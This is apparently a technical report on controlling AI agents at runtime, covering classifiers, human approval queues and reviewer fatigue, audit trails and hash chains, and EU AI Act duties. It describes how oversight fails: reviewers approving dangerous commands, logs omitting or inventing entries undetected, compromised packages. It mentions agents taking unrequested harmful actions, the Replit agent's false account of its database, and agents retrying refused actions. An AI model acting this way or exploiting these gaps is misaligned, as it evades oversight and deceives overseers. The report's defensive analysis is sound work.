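Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This result is consistent with the experiment, but the comparison was not controlled. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions from accounts that shared their data.

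According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. For those users, a classifier that misses 17 per cent of overeager actions is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Written rules can also fail where a classifier might succeed. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the rule that flagged the husband's email to his wife could not use permission given in a sentence. A classifier that read his message could have recognised that permission.

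### Letting the classifier only tighten the rules

A firm can use a classifier for these cases without letting it relax a written rule. The layer evaluates both and applies the stricter result:

```
strictness:  ALLOW < STEP_UP < DENY
decision = stricter_of(written_rules(action), classifier(action))
```

If the finance agent proposes a payment to an account that is not on the firm's list, the written rules block it regardless of the classifier's output. If the account is listed and the amount is within the limits, the classifier can still refer the payment to a person for review, for example when the invoice describes roof repairs but the supplier sells printer paper. The classifier may therefore miss a bad payment that the rules allow, but it cannot release one that they forbid.

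Claude Code follows part of this design. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, rules that deny an action or require the user's approval apply before the classifier. The company's documentation describes the classifier's softer, editable rules as "not a hard policy boundary" and directs administrators to centrally managed deny rules for actions that must never run. Parallax also applies written prohibitions first. In both systems, however, a written rule can permit some actions without a classifier examining them. This saves time on routine work. Fokou measured less than a millisecond for a decision by written rules, compared with about two seconds for one by the classifier or the language model. But a permission written too broadly lets actions through without the second check.

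The written rules still have to cover the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* accepts that every probabilistic defence will miss something, and argues that model-based protections cannot be the only safeguard. If a firm cannot tolerate even one export of its full customer database, it should remove the agent's ability to export it.

Even a classifier that can only tighten the rules can delay valid insurance claims, so any claim it objects to should go to a person who must decide by a deadline.

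## Human approval queues

When the layer escalates an action, it adds it to an approval queue, where the action waits for a human reviewer to approve or reject it. For example, if the classifier flags the printer-paper supplier's invoice for roof repairs, the layer holds the payment for review. The reviewer may find that the supplier has bought a roofing firm, or that the invoice belongs to someone else.

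### From flag to decision

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common scheme in which software blocks whatever a deny rule covers, releases whatever an allow rule covers, and sends everything else to a person. The approval queue therefore receives every action that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, and it grows whenever the agent gets a new tool. A firm can instead let unlisted actions run unless a classifier flags them, which keeps the queue shorter but releases whatever the classifier misses.

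The reviewer of the roofing invoice needs to see the amount, the payee, the reason for the flag, the purchase order and the supplier's earlier invoices. She also needs to know how long the payment can wait and whether the firm could get the money back. The screen should keep the agent's summary separate from the documents, because a summary such as "routine supplier payment" would hide the only problem with the payment.

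The reviewer should be able to approve the payment, refuse it with a reason, edit it, or ask for evidence such as a signed work order. If she edits the payment, for instance by reducing it to the sum on the purchase order, the authorization layer checks the new version. If she can't ask for evidence, then when she is unsure she has to choose between paying an invoice she doubts and refusing a supplier who may be owed the money.

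The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. Refusal is a reasonable default for the invoice, since the supplier is paid late but the finance team can resubmit the payment. A wrong refusal does more harm with an insurance claim, so an unanswered case should go to a supervisor with a new deadline. Approval by default would let every escalated action through when no reviewers were working. The facts may also change before a reviewer approves an action, so the layer has to check the action again before carrying it out.

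### What deployed systems offer

The survey in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask for human approval while the agent is running, and in many of those the approver is the user who assigned the task and is waiting for the result. A finance department's queue would usually have separate reviewers, so the survey is only a partial guide to it.

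The systems differ in when they request human approval. Claude Code's default mode at the time requested it before each action, while Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode requested it only when an action would leave the sandbox. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent escalate when its own confidence falls below a threshold.

Most commonly, the reviewer can allow an action, deny it, or allow it and have the system remember the choice. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action. The coding agent Devin accepts comments on its plans, which comes closest to a request for evidence. The survey has no category for what happens when no one responds.

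Many approval prompts contain little to base a decision on, and everyday prompts about a single command contain the least. By default, ChatGPT's Actions feature and the agent Manus ask whether to allow an action without providing any context. Claude Code displays the raw command. Some systems show more, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, but mostly for file edits and plans.

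Most of the systems also have some way of asking less often, and Wang and colleagues find a drawback in each.

| Way of asking less often | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remember an "always allow" answer | Claude Code, Manus | Each click permanently widens what the agent may do |
| Let actions inside a sandbox run | Codex, GitHub Copilot | Someone has to configure the sandbox correctly |
| Approve a plan once | Devin | The reviewer no longer examines each step |
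| Grant permission for a session | Copilot's command-line tool | One answer covers everything that follows |
| Skip approvals altogether | Cursor's Auto-Run mode | No person checks anything |

The survey relies on public documentation, and products have changed since April. It found no deployed system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March, does much of this. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

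### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic published a study in August 2026 of how well people catch dangerous commands, to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

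The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: about 12 to 16 per cent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only six that the testers refused.

Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. But Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session. If reviewers at work did the same, they would miss most dangerous commands even when well rested.

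Another explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also describe anchoring, in which people who see a system's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. An approval prompt encourages both because it presents an action the agent has already chosen.

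Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. Auto mode's low false positive rate in ordinary work makes blanket refusal an unlikely explanation for its 89 per cent, but Anthropic's announcement has no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands.

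The same announcement reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were safe.

The 13.6 per cent probably does not apply to payment or claims staff. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and the prompts interrupted their work. A payments clerk's job is to review payments, and she knows the suppliers and may have to explain a bad payment. She would also find more than one problem per session. But she would do the job for months and might have a daily target.

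The untrained participants in Yan's simulated errands did better. The most lenient group, those who had written standing rules, still refused 33 per cent of the overreaching actions they were prompted to approve. An agent reading private messages is easier to recognise as overreach than a line of code is, and overreach came up often, so participants had more reason to look for it. Reviewers' performance evidently varies with the material, so a firm has to measure how well its own reviewers do.

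### Forty hours of review a day

The classifier in the earlier example flagged 483 actions a day, 83 of them unauthorized, and missed another 17. At five minutes each, the 483 reviews take

483 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 40 hours.

If each person has six productive hours, the firm needs seven reviewers. The number of unauthorized actions that get through depends on how many of the 83 the reviewers stop.

| Share of unauthorized actions that reviewers stop | Stopped | Approved by mistake | Total getting through, with the 17 missed |
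|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 8 | 25 |
| 60% | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| 13.6% | 11 | 72 | 89 |
| 5% | 4 | 79 | 96 |

If the layer refused everything the classifier flagged, the only unauthorized actions to get through would be the 17 it missed. Reviewers are there to release the 400 legitimate actions that were also flagged, but whenever they release an unauthorized one by mistake, they undo a correct flag. At 13.6 per cent, the firm pays for 40 hours of review a day and releases 72 unauthorized actions the classifier had caught. It might do better to refuse flagged actions and have the agent look for another way, as auto mode does. That works for code, but a supplier or claimant who is owed money still needs someone who can release the payment.

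Seven reviewers have 42 hours a day between them, which leaves almost no slack. If flags rise by a tenth, the work takes 44 hours and the queue grows by about 27 actions a day. If the agents work through the weekend and the reviewers do not, the reviewers will have three days of flags to handle on Monday, including Monday's own. That is 1,449 flags, or nearly three days of work, and many of the actions will time out before anyone reviews them.

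A stricter classifier quickly makes human review unaffordable. Used alone, the first stage of auto mode would flag almost 8,600 actions a day, which would take about 120 reviewers to check. If they stopped 90 per cent of the unauthorized ones, 16 would get through instead of 25. The firm would employ 113 more people to stop nine more actions, assuming the larger team remained as careful as the original seven.

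### When more escalation makes things worse

They might not. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the day's cases add up. The probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before attention begins to slip. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th case, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onward.

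Turan, an independent researcher, applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, after labelling 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulation escalated those at or above a threshold. The best result always came from an intermediate threshold, because a high one lets dangerous actions run without review and a low one sends the reviewer so many cases that fatigue lets dangerous actions through.

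| Reviews before attention slips | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions getting through at that share | If everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No human reviewers took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed shape of the fatigue curve. The percentages are also no guide to how much to escalate, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 in the firm's workload.

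The formula is more useful for dividing up the work. Each of the firm's seven reviewers handles 69 cases a day. With C at 25, they would stop 72 per cent of the unauthorized actions on average, and about 41 would get through in total. If the same 40 hours of review were split among 14 people, they would stop about 97 per cent, and about 20 would get through. But the formula assumes that fresh reviewers never make mistakes. If they catch 17 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, shorter shifts will help much less.

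Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Simulated reviewers are weak evidence about people, but the result is a reason to give reviewers written criteria, so that a decision depends less on who handles the case.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

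Qualified doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed off on decisions, but their signatures are little evidence that anyone reviewed the claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PXDX let them reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

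Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor describing the process: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reported. If a denial requires only a comparison of codes, a written rule can make it and the doctor's signature adds nothing. But a doctor cannot exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds when a denial requires it. The distinction also matters legally, because many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files.

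Members of Cigna's plans sued the company in California, alleging that it had not reviewed their claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively. A congressional committee asked for internal documents, and state and federal regulators began examining the practice. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. Those refusals came from a different process, and people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case, so the figure does not show how many PXDX denials were wrong.

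In the continuing litigation, a group of plan members asked a federal court in California on October 30, 2026, to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

PXDX weakens the case for relying on training alone to protect an approval queue, although it was not an AI agent and the doctors were approving refusals instead of payments. If the system makes one answer almost effortless and the volume leaves no time for any other, a professional may give that answer as readily as a paid tester.

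### Asking less and showing more

The obvious remedy is to escalate fewer actions, but the evidence for it is mixed. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports it, though that decline may reflect who reached the later prompts. In Yan's study, people who received ten prompts refused a slightly smaller share of the overreaching actions than people who received 18. That difference may be due to chance, but the study shows no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful.

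Fewer approval prompts save time, provided the actions that skip review are safe. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that letting sandboxed actions run without approval reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent. They also describe RTBAS, a research system that asks for approval only when an action is risky. In its developers' tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack with little loss of useful work.

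People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch 39 per cent of dangerous ones, because some of the rejections must concern taste or efficiency.

But approving a plan can create false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. The authorization layer therefore has to hold the agent to the approved plan. If a reviewer approves archiving three unused tables and the agent proposes deleting a fourth, the layer should send the deletion back to the queue.

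For single actions, the screen can show the effect instead of the command, which would address the unclear prompts that Zhong and colleagues found. For a database change, it could show that the command removes 12,000 orders and that the latest backup is nine hours old. It could show the roofing payment beside the supplier's usual invoices, which are for paper and come to a few hundred dollars each.

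A better display may help because it contains more facts or because it arranges them better. The user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is designed to separate these effects. It divides 80 volunteers among four interfaces. Two of these contain identical facts, but one lists earlier events by time and the other links them to the consequence that the proposed action would complete. With 20 people per interface, only a fairly large difference would be convincing.

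### Testing and supporting the reviewers

A firm can test its reviewers by planting cases whose correct answer it already knows, much as Anthropic's vendor did. If it adds ten forbidden payments a day to the queue, it has 200 results after 20 working days. A measured catch rate of 90 per cent would then have a margin of error of about four percentage points. For each of the seven reviewers, the margin would be about 11 points, which is too wide to rank them. Reviewing the planted payments takes 50 minutes a day, and the layer must block them even if a reviewer approves them.

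Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also recommend tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, a pattern that would have stood out at Cigna. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the firm times reviews can leave a file open without reading it.

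Planted cases reveal poor review but do not give reviewers a reason to refuse requests. If the finance team rewards reviewers for clearing the queue, questioning a doubtful invoice slows them down and may lead to an argument with a manager. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. Their paper draws on research into human oversight and does not test these measures on agents, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is still strong, and under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems should likewise be able to override them.

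For irreversible actions, the firm can require a second reviewer. If their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers who each catch 90 per cent of unauthorized actions will together catch 99 per cent, while two who each catch 13.6 per cent will together catch 25 per cent. If 50 of the 483 daily cases are irreversible, the second reviews add about four hours of work a day, enough to require an eighth reviewer.

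The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer, or they may anchor on it and simply confirm it. It also helps if the two start from different material. One could read the invoice while the other calls the supplier on a number already in the firm's records.

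## Audit trails and what they prove

Two careful reviewers can still approve a bad refund, and months later a customer, an auditor or a court may ask how it happened. The answer depends on what the authorization layer stored at the time. A decision record is a stored account of one authorization decision. An audit trail collects these records and the execution results in order.

### One refund on record

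Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp buys another, which also arrives cracked, and asks for 90 dollars again. This would bring her total for the month to 180 dollars, above the 100-dollar limit, so the layer escalates the refund and a reviewer approves it. A useful record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Support agent 3.2, with the model's name and digests of the agent's code and tool descriptions |
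| Principal | The online shop |
| Delegation chain | Shop, then customer service manager, then support agent |
| Action and parameters | Refund 90 dollars to the card used for order 20518 |
| Facts consulted | Price of 90 dollars (order database); box damaged on delivery (courier); 90 dollars already refunded this month (payment ledger) |
| Policy version | Refund policy 14, which sends monthly totals above 100 dollars to a person |
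| Outcome | Escalated, then allowed |
| Reviewer | Employee 112, who approved the refund after viewing a photograph |
| Time | Proposed 10:02, approved 10:31, sent 10:31 |
| Execution result | Payment service confirmed the refund and returned a reference number |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar set of fields, with separate ones for the action the model proposed and the command that ran, so that an investigator can compare the two. It also recommends that an approval carry a signature or token tied to the specific action. A name alone would be weak evidence, since anyone who can write to the log could add it.

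An auditor can't check whether a policy was followed if the record lacks a fact needed to apply it, however many other events the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the policy undecidable in that case. For example, if a shop requires approval before payment and the record has the reviewer's name but no approval time, the record doesn't show whether approval came first.

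The layer should record refusals too. Suppose the agent first proposes a refund of 120 dollars, the layer refuses, and the agent then proposes 90. A log of completed refunds would show an ordinary payment of 90 dollars. If the refusal were also recorded, an auditor would ask whether the agent had corrected the price or just found an amount the layer would approve. A record of a deferral can also explain why a customer waited nine days for her money.

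An agent that keeps retrying refused actions can also flood a log with refusals. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a product from their company, Aurite AI, that lists attempted actions its policy does not define. Repeated attempts at the same type of action update one row instead of adding new ones.

### Three records in a chain

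A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. The software calculates a digest, a short code that depends on the whole record, and stores it in the next record. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same digest. A toy version is enough to show how the chain works:

digest = remainder of (31 × previous digest + refund in dollars) ÷ 997.

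| Record | Refund | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 856 |
| 3 | 25 | 856 | 639 |

If someone later changes the second refund from 60 to 160 dollars, the digest of record 2 becomes 956. Record 3 still contains 856, so the change is detectable. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because record 3, which contains 856, would then follow a record with the digest 90.

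The chain doesn't protect the last record, because no record follows it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain alone detected every change except the one at the end. Their full system, which also calculates a digest for each batch of records, caught all ten.

Someone who controls the whole log can also recalculate the digests of all the records after the altered one. In the example, they would change the previous digest in record 3 to 956, and record 3's own digest would become 748, making the chain consistent again. Signatures help if the person lacks the signing key, but an operator with both the database and the key can sign the new version.

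The shop can close this gap by sending the latest digest to an independent timestamping service every evening. The service then has a signed note that the digest was 639 on that date. The rewritten log ends in 748, so an auditor can tell that someone changed it. The service receives only the digest, not the customers' data. Entries written since the last timestamp can still be changed without detection.

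Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their digests on a public blockchain. They estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-cost network, with one digest for every 100 records, and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. They did not test alternatives to a blockchain, but they consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organizations that have not agreed on a trusted intermediary.

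### What an intact chain can hide

A hash chain protects the records it receives, but cannot show that the log contains every action. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on the software that runs a coding agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain, then made the software omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

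Records can also be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with the software. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the unmodified coding tool SWE-agent rejected a reply from the model and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a log that looked complete.

Checking such a log against another source exposes alterations more reliably than reading it carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a majority of three human readers identified 37 per cent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the originals. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the log with a separate one of the agent's model traffic and processes exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests covered short coding tasks, so the rates may not apply to payments.

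An authorization gateway can supply this second account of an agent's actions, because the agent does not write the gateway's log. A log from a hook inside the agent's own program is much less independent. The shop still has to compare the gateway's log with the payment ledger to find refunds that bypassed the gateway.

A chain also preserves false inputs. If the courier wrongly records a box as damaged, the layer can sign and store the error with no indication of a problem. In *AIREP*, an experimental format for evidence about AI decisions, Abak (2026) notes more generally that a valid signature does not establish that a report is true.

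A second log can repeat a falsehood in the first if both get their information from the same source. Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's log, so the log of model traffic also recorded a pass. A separate record of how the test program ended exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the test had failed. In the lamp example, a photograph from the customer would be more useful than a second copy of the courier's entry.

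### Authorized, executed, explained and right

An investigator needs to establish what the layer authorized, what the payment service executed, why the agent proposed the refund, and whether the refund was right.

A decision record is good evidence of whether an action was authorized, because it contains the exact action, the policy and the reviewer, and the authorization layer itself made the decision. But a note of approval in the agent's own log is not enough. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the constructed example of a firm that requires a person to use a separate server to authorize each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy, even if the user did confirm it in the chat.

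Proving that the refund was executed requires confirmation from the payment service. Abak distinguishes records of the decision, the instruction, the execution and the observed effect, and warns that none of them proves the next. If the connection fails just after the authorization layer allows the refund, the layer should record the result as unknown, because the payment service may have sent the money before its reply was lost. The shop can then look up the refund by its idempotency key and add the answer as a new record.

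Abak also compares digests of the authorized and executed actions. If the layer authorized 90 dollars and the executor reports 900, the digests differ. Matching digests show only that the executor's report agrees with the authorization. The payment ledger is better evidence that the money moved, and the customer's bank can confirm that it arrived.

The reason for the proposal is harder to establish. The agent may write that it proposed the refund because the photograph showed a crack, but a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with what influenced its choice. The Replit agent's false account of its database shows that even simple factual statements need checking. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records, partly because its form varies from model to model and because providers may prohibit logging it.

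An investigator could test the explanation by running the same request 20 times with the photograph and 20 times without it. If the agent proposes the refund equally often, the photograph probably made little difference. She can run this test only if she still has the original messages and the same model. The results would show how the agent tends to behave, but they may not establish what caused one proposal in March.

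Whether the refund was right depends on facts and judgments outside the record. Someone has to determine whether the lamp was cracked and whether the shop's policy treats customers fairly.

### Five dimensions of auditability

In a paper that first appeared in April 2026, Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions. They argue that an auditor needs all five to reach a defensible verdict, and that a runtime layer directly supports four of them.

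| Dimension | What an auditor needs | Support from a runtime layer |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Enough detail to reconstruct each action | Direct |
| Lifecycle coverage | Refusals, retries, approvals and handovers | Direct |
| Policy checkability | The facts needed to apply each rule | Direct |
| Responsibility attribution | The people and components behind an action | Partial |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against undetected changes | Direct |

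Their evidence that this is feasible comes from Aegis, a layer that several of the researchers helped develop. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to tool calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99 per cent of them. It blocked all 48 selected attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, while writing signed, hash-chained records.

These results show that a firm can check and record actions without much delay. They provide less evidence of how useful the records would be in an investigation, because the researchers did not fully audit a deployed system. The researchers also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools.

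An audit trail only partly shows who was responsible, because the authorization layer usually receives a request from the last agent in a chain. Suppose the shop's support agent passes the refund to a payment agent, which uses another company's plug-in. The layer can record the payment agent and its session, but it can't record that the support agent started the task or who chose the plug-in unless someone passes along the earlier steps.

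Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the audit record include the requesting agent's identity, a link to that agent's own record and the limits of the authority it passed on. When the agents belong to different organizations, a signed token should confirm that authority. These additions would fill much of the gap, provided every agent in the chain keeps compatible records. They would not settle how to divide responsibility if the support agent misread the complaint and the payment agent ignored a warning.

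Oswal and Cadeddu note that when an agent acts with an employee's credentials, no one can tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee took an action.

### A complete log of a compromised agent

The agent itself may also have changed since the shop approved it. Oswal and Cadeddu divide agent governance into five "primitives": discovering which agents exist, identifying them, deciding what they may do, recording what happened, and tracking what each agent is made of (which they call supply chain).

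In one example, someone replaces a software package that an agent depends on with a compromised version. The agent still has a valid identity and requests only permitted actions, so the authorization layer correctly allows and records them. The log is accurate, but nothing in it indicates that the agent's software has changed.

A changed tool description can have a similar effect, because the model reads it when choosing what to do. If someone rewrites the description of the refund tool, the agent may start proposing refunds where it used to offer replacements, even though its code hasn't changed. The record therefore needs more than a name such as "support agent 3.2". Digests of the program, its packages, its instructions and its tool descriptions would let an investigator see which of them changed between a good decision and a bad one.

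The model is harder to identify if another company runs it. The shop can record the model name and version that the provider reports, but it can't calculate a digest without having the model itself. If the provider changes the model but reports the same name and version, the shop can't detect the change from its record.

Oswal and Cadeddu's own product does not yet check the supply chain when it authorizes an action. It was running in only a few private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes. But their argument for recording an agent's components doesn't depend on the product.

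### Replaying a decision

If the organization has the action, the facts and the policy, it can rerun the decision. With written rules, the result should match the original. A different result may point to a bug, a missing fact or an altered record.

The shop has to keep its old policies to replay past decisions correctly. Refund policy 14 may have a monthly limit of 100 dollars, while policy 15 has a limit of 200. Replaying the second lamp refund under policy 15 would wrongly suggest that the layer should have let it through without a reviewer. *CATP* (2026) describes receipts that include a digest of the policy from the time of the decision. The shop can use the digest to confirm that an old policy file is genuine, but not to recreate a deleted one.

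*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) describes a commercial system that recalculates a decision and checks for missing evidence, an altered record, a changed policy or a materially different risk score. A different score is harder to interpret if it comes from a language model, because the model's output may vary between runs or the model may no longer be available. The audit record should therefore include the original score and the model version.

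Replay repeats any error in the stored facts, but it can help the shop test a new rule. Before lowering the limit per refund to 80 dollars, the shop could apply the new limit to last month's records and count how many more refunds it would stop. The count would be an estimate, since agents and customers might behave differently under the new rule.

### Disclosing gaps and reading the log

An auditor also needs to know what the log leaves out. Wang's system lists how much control it has over each type of connection. With some types it can stop an action before it runs, but with others it only imports a report afterwards. In a private test set of 96 agent runs, the system received 51.6 per cent of the records expected at each stage. Wang attributes the low figure to the deliberate inclusion of systems that provide weaker evidence.

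The shop could similarly disclose that the layer can stop card refunds, receives a nightly list of store credits, and has no information about replacement parcels. An exported log should also include the dates it covers and a note on whether any records are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu recommend marking an export as incomplete whenever the software cannot determine this.

These gaps affect what the shop can claim. Suppose it says that a person approved every refund above the monthly limit in March. One such refund with no recorded approval would disprove the claim, provided the approval log is complete. To prove the claim, the shop would need evidence that it had found every such refund and that each had a valid approval. Zhao and colleagues recommend calling the claim undecidable if an essential log is missing, rather than assuming compliance or a violation.

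Somebody also has to compare the records regularly. Suppose a new fault causes five wrong 90-dollar refunds to bypass the gateway each day, costing the shop 450 dollars a day. If the shop compares the gateway's log with the payment ledger every month, the fault could cost up to 13,500 dollars before anyone notices. With the same log, a weekly comparison would reduce this to 3,150 dollars, and a daily one to 450.

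Automated checks also need to be tested. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a component meant to verify their records checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. A report of "no errors" could mean either that the log was sound or that the checker was disconnected. The shop can test its own comparison by adding a fake refund with no matching decision to a copy of the payment ledger. If the software does not flag the refund, the shop needs to repair the comparison before relying on its other results.

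## Legal duties that a runtime check can and cannot meet

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the term "high-risk" for a defined set of systems. That category can include a small consumer loan, even though the bank could reverse its decision the next day. It probably doesn't include the export of 30,000 customer records, which is high-risk in the ordinary sense because it could harm many people and can't be undone. A firm therefore has to compare its agent's purpose with the Act before it can work out how much a runtime authorization layer helps it comply.

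### Which agents the Act treats as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Annex III matters more for agents that move money, change infrastructure, settle claims or handle customer records.

| What the agent does | Listed in Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Pays suppliers, refunds customers or buys goods | No |
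| Assesses a person's creditworthiness or sets a credit score | Yes, point 5(b), except to detect financial fraud |
| Assesses risk and sets prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes, point 5(c) |
| Settles a home insurance claim | No |
| Decides for a public authority whether a person may receive, keep or must repay essential benefits | Yes, point 5(a) |
| Acts as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes, point 2 |
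| Changes an online shop's database | No |
| Answers parcel enquiries or exports customer records | No |

A new task can put an agent on the list. If the online shop lets its support agent decide which customers can afford to pay in instalments, the agent is assessing creditworthiness, which is a listed use. A claims agent would be covered if the insurer also used the agent's assessments to price a customer's health insurance.

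The scope of the infrastructure entry depends on the meaning of "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the preamble, automation, convenience and better performance are not safety functions. The entry would therefore probably cover an agent that controls a water company's chlorine levels but not one that speeds up its billing database.

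A system with a listed use can be exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming loan documents. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

The July amendment also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, they now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

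Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A bank that starts using a credit agent in November 2027 might therefore have more time. But firms often change an agent's model, instructions and tools, and any of these changes could end the exemption.

Firms still have legal duties when their agents fall outside Annex III. Since August 2026, providers have had to design customer-facing AI so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Firms must also help their staff understand AI. The rules on payment liability, insurance claims and personal data apply whether or not an agent is high-risk.

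### Six duties and what the layer supplies

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A bank that builds a credit agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

| Duty | What a runtime layer supplies | What is still missing | Who remains responsible |
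|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A way to reduce some identified risks, and data on refused actions | Finding the risks, testing the system, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Provider |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of proposed actions, decisions and approvals | Events that never reach the layer, such as the calculation of a credit score | Provider |
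| Human oversight (Article 14) | A way to hold actions, override them and stop the agent | People who understand the system's limits and have time to intervene | Provider for the design, deployer for the people |
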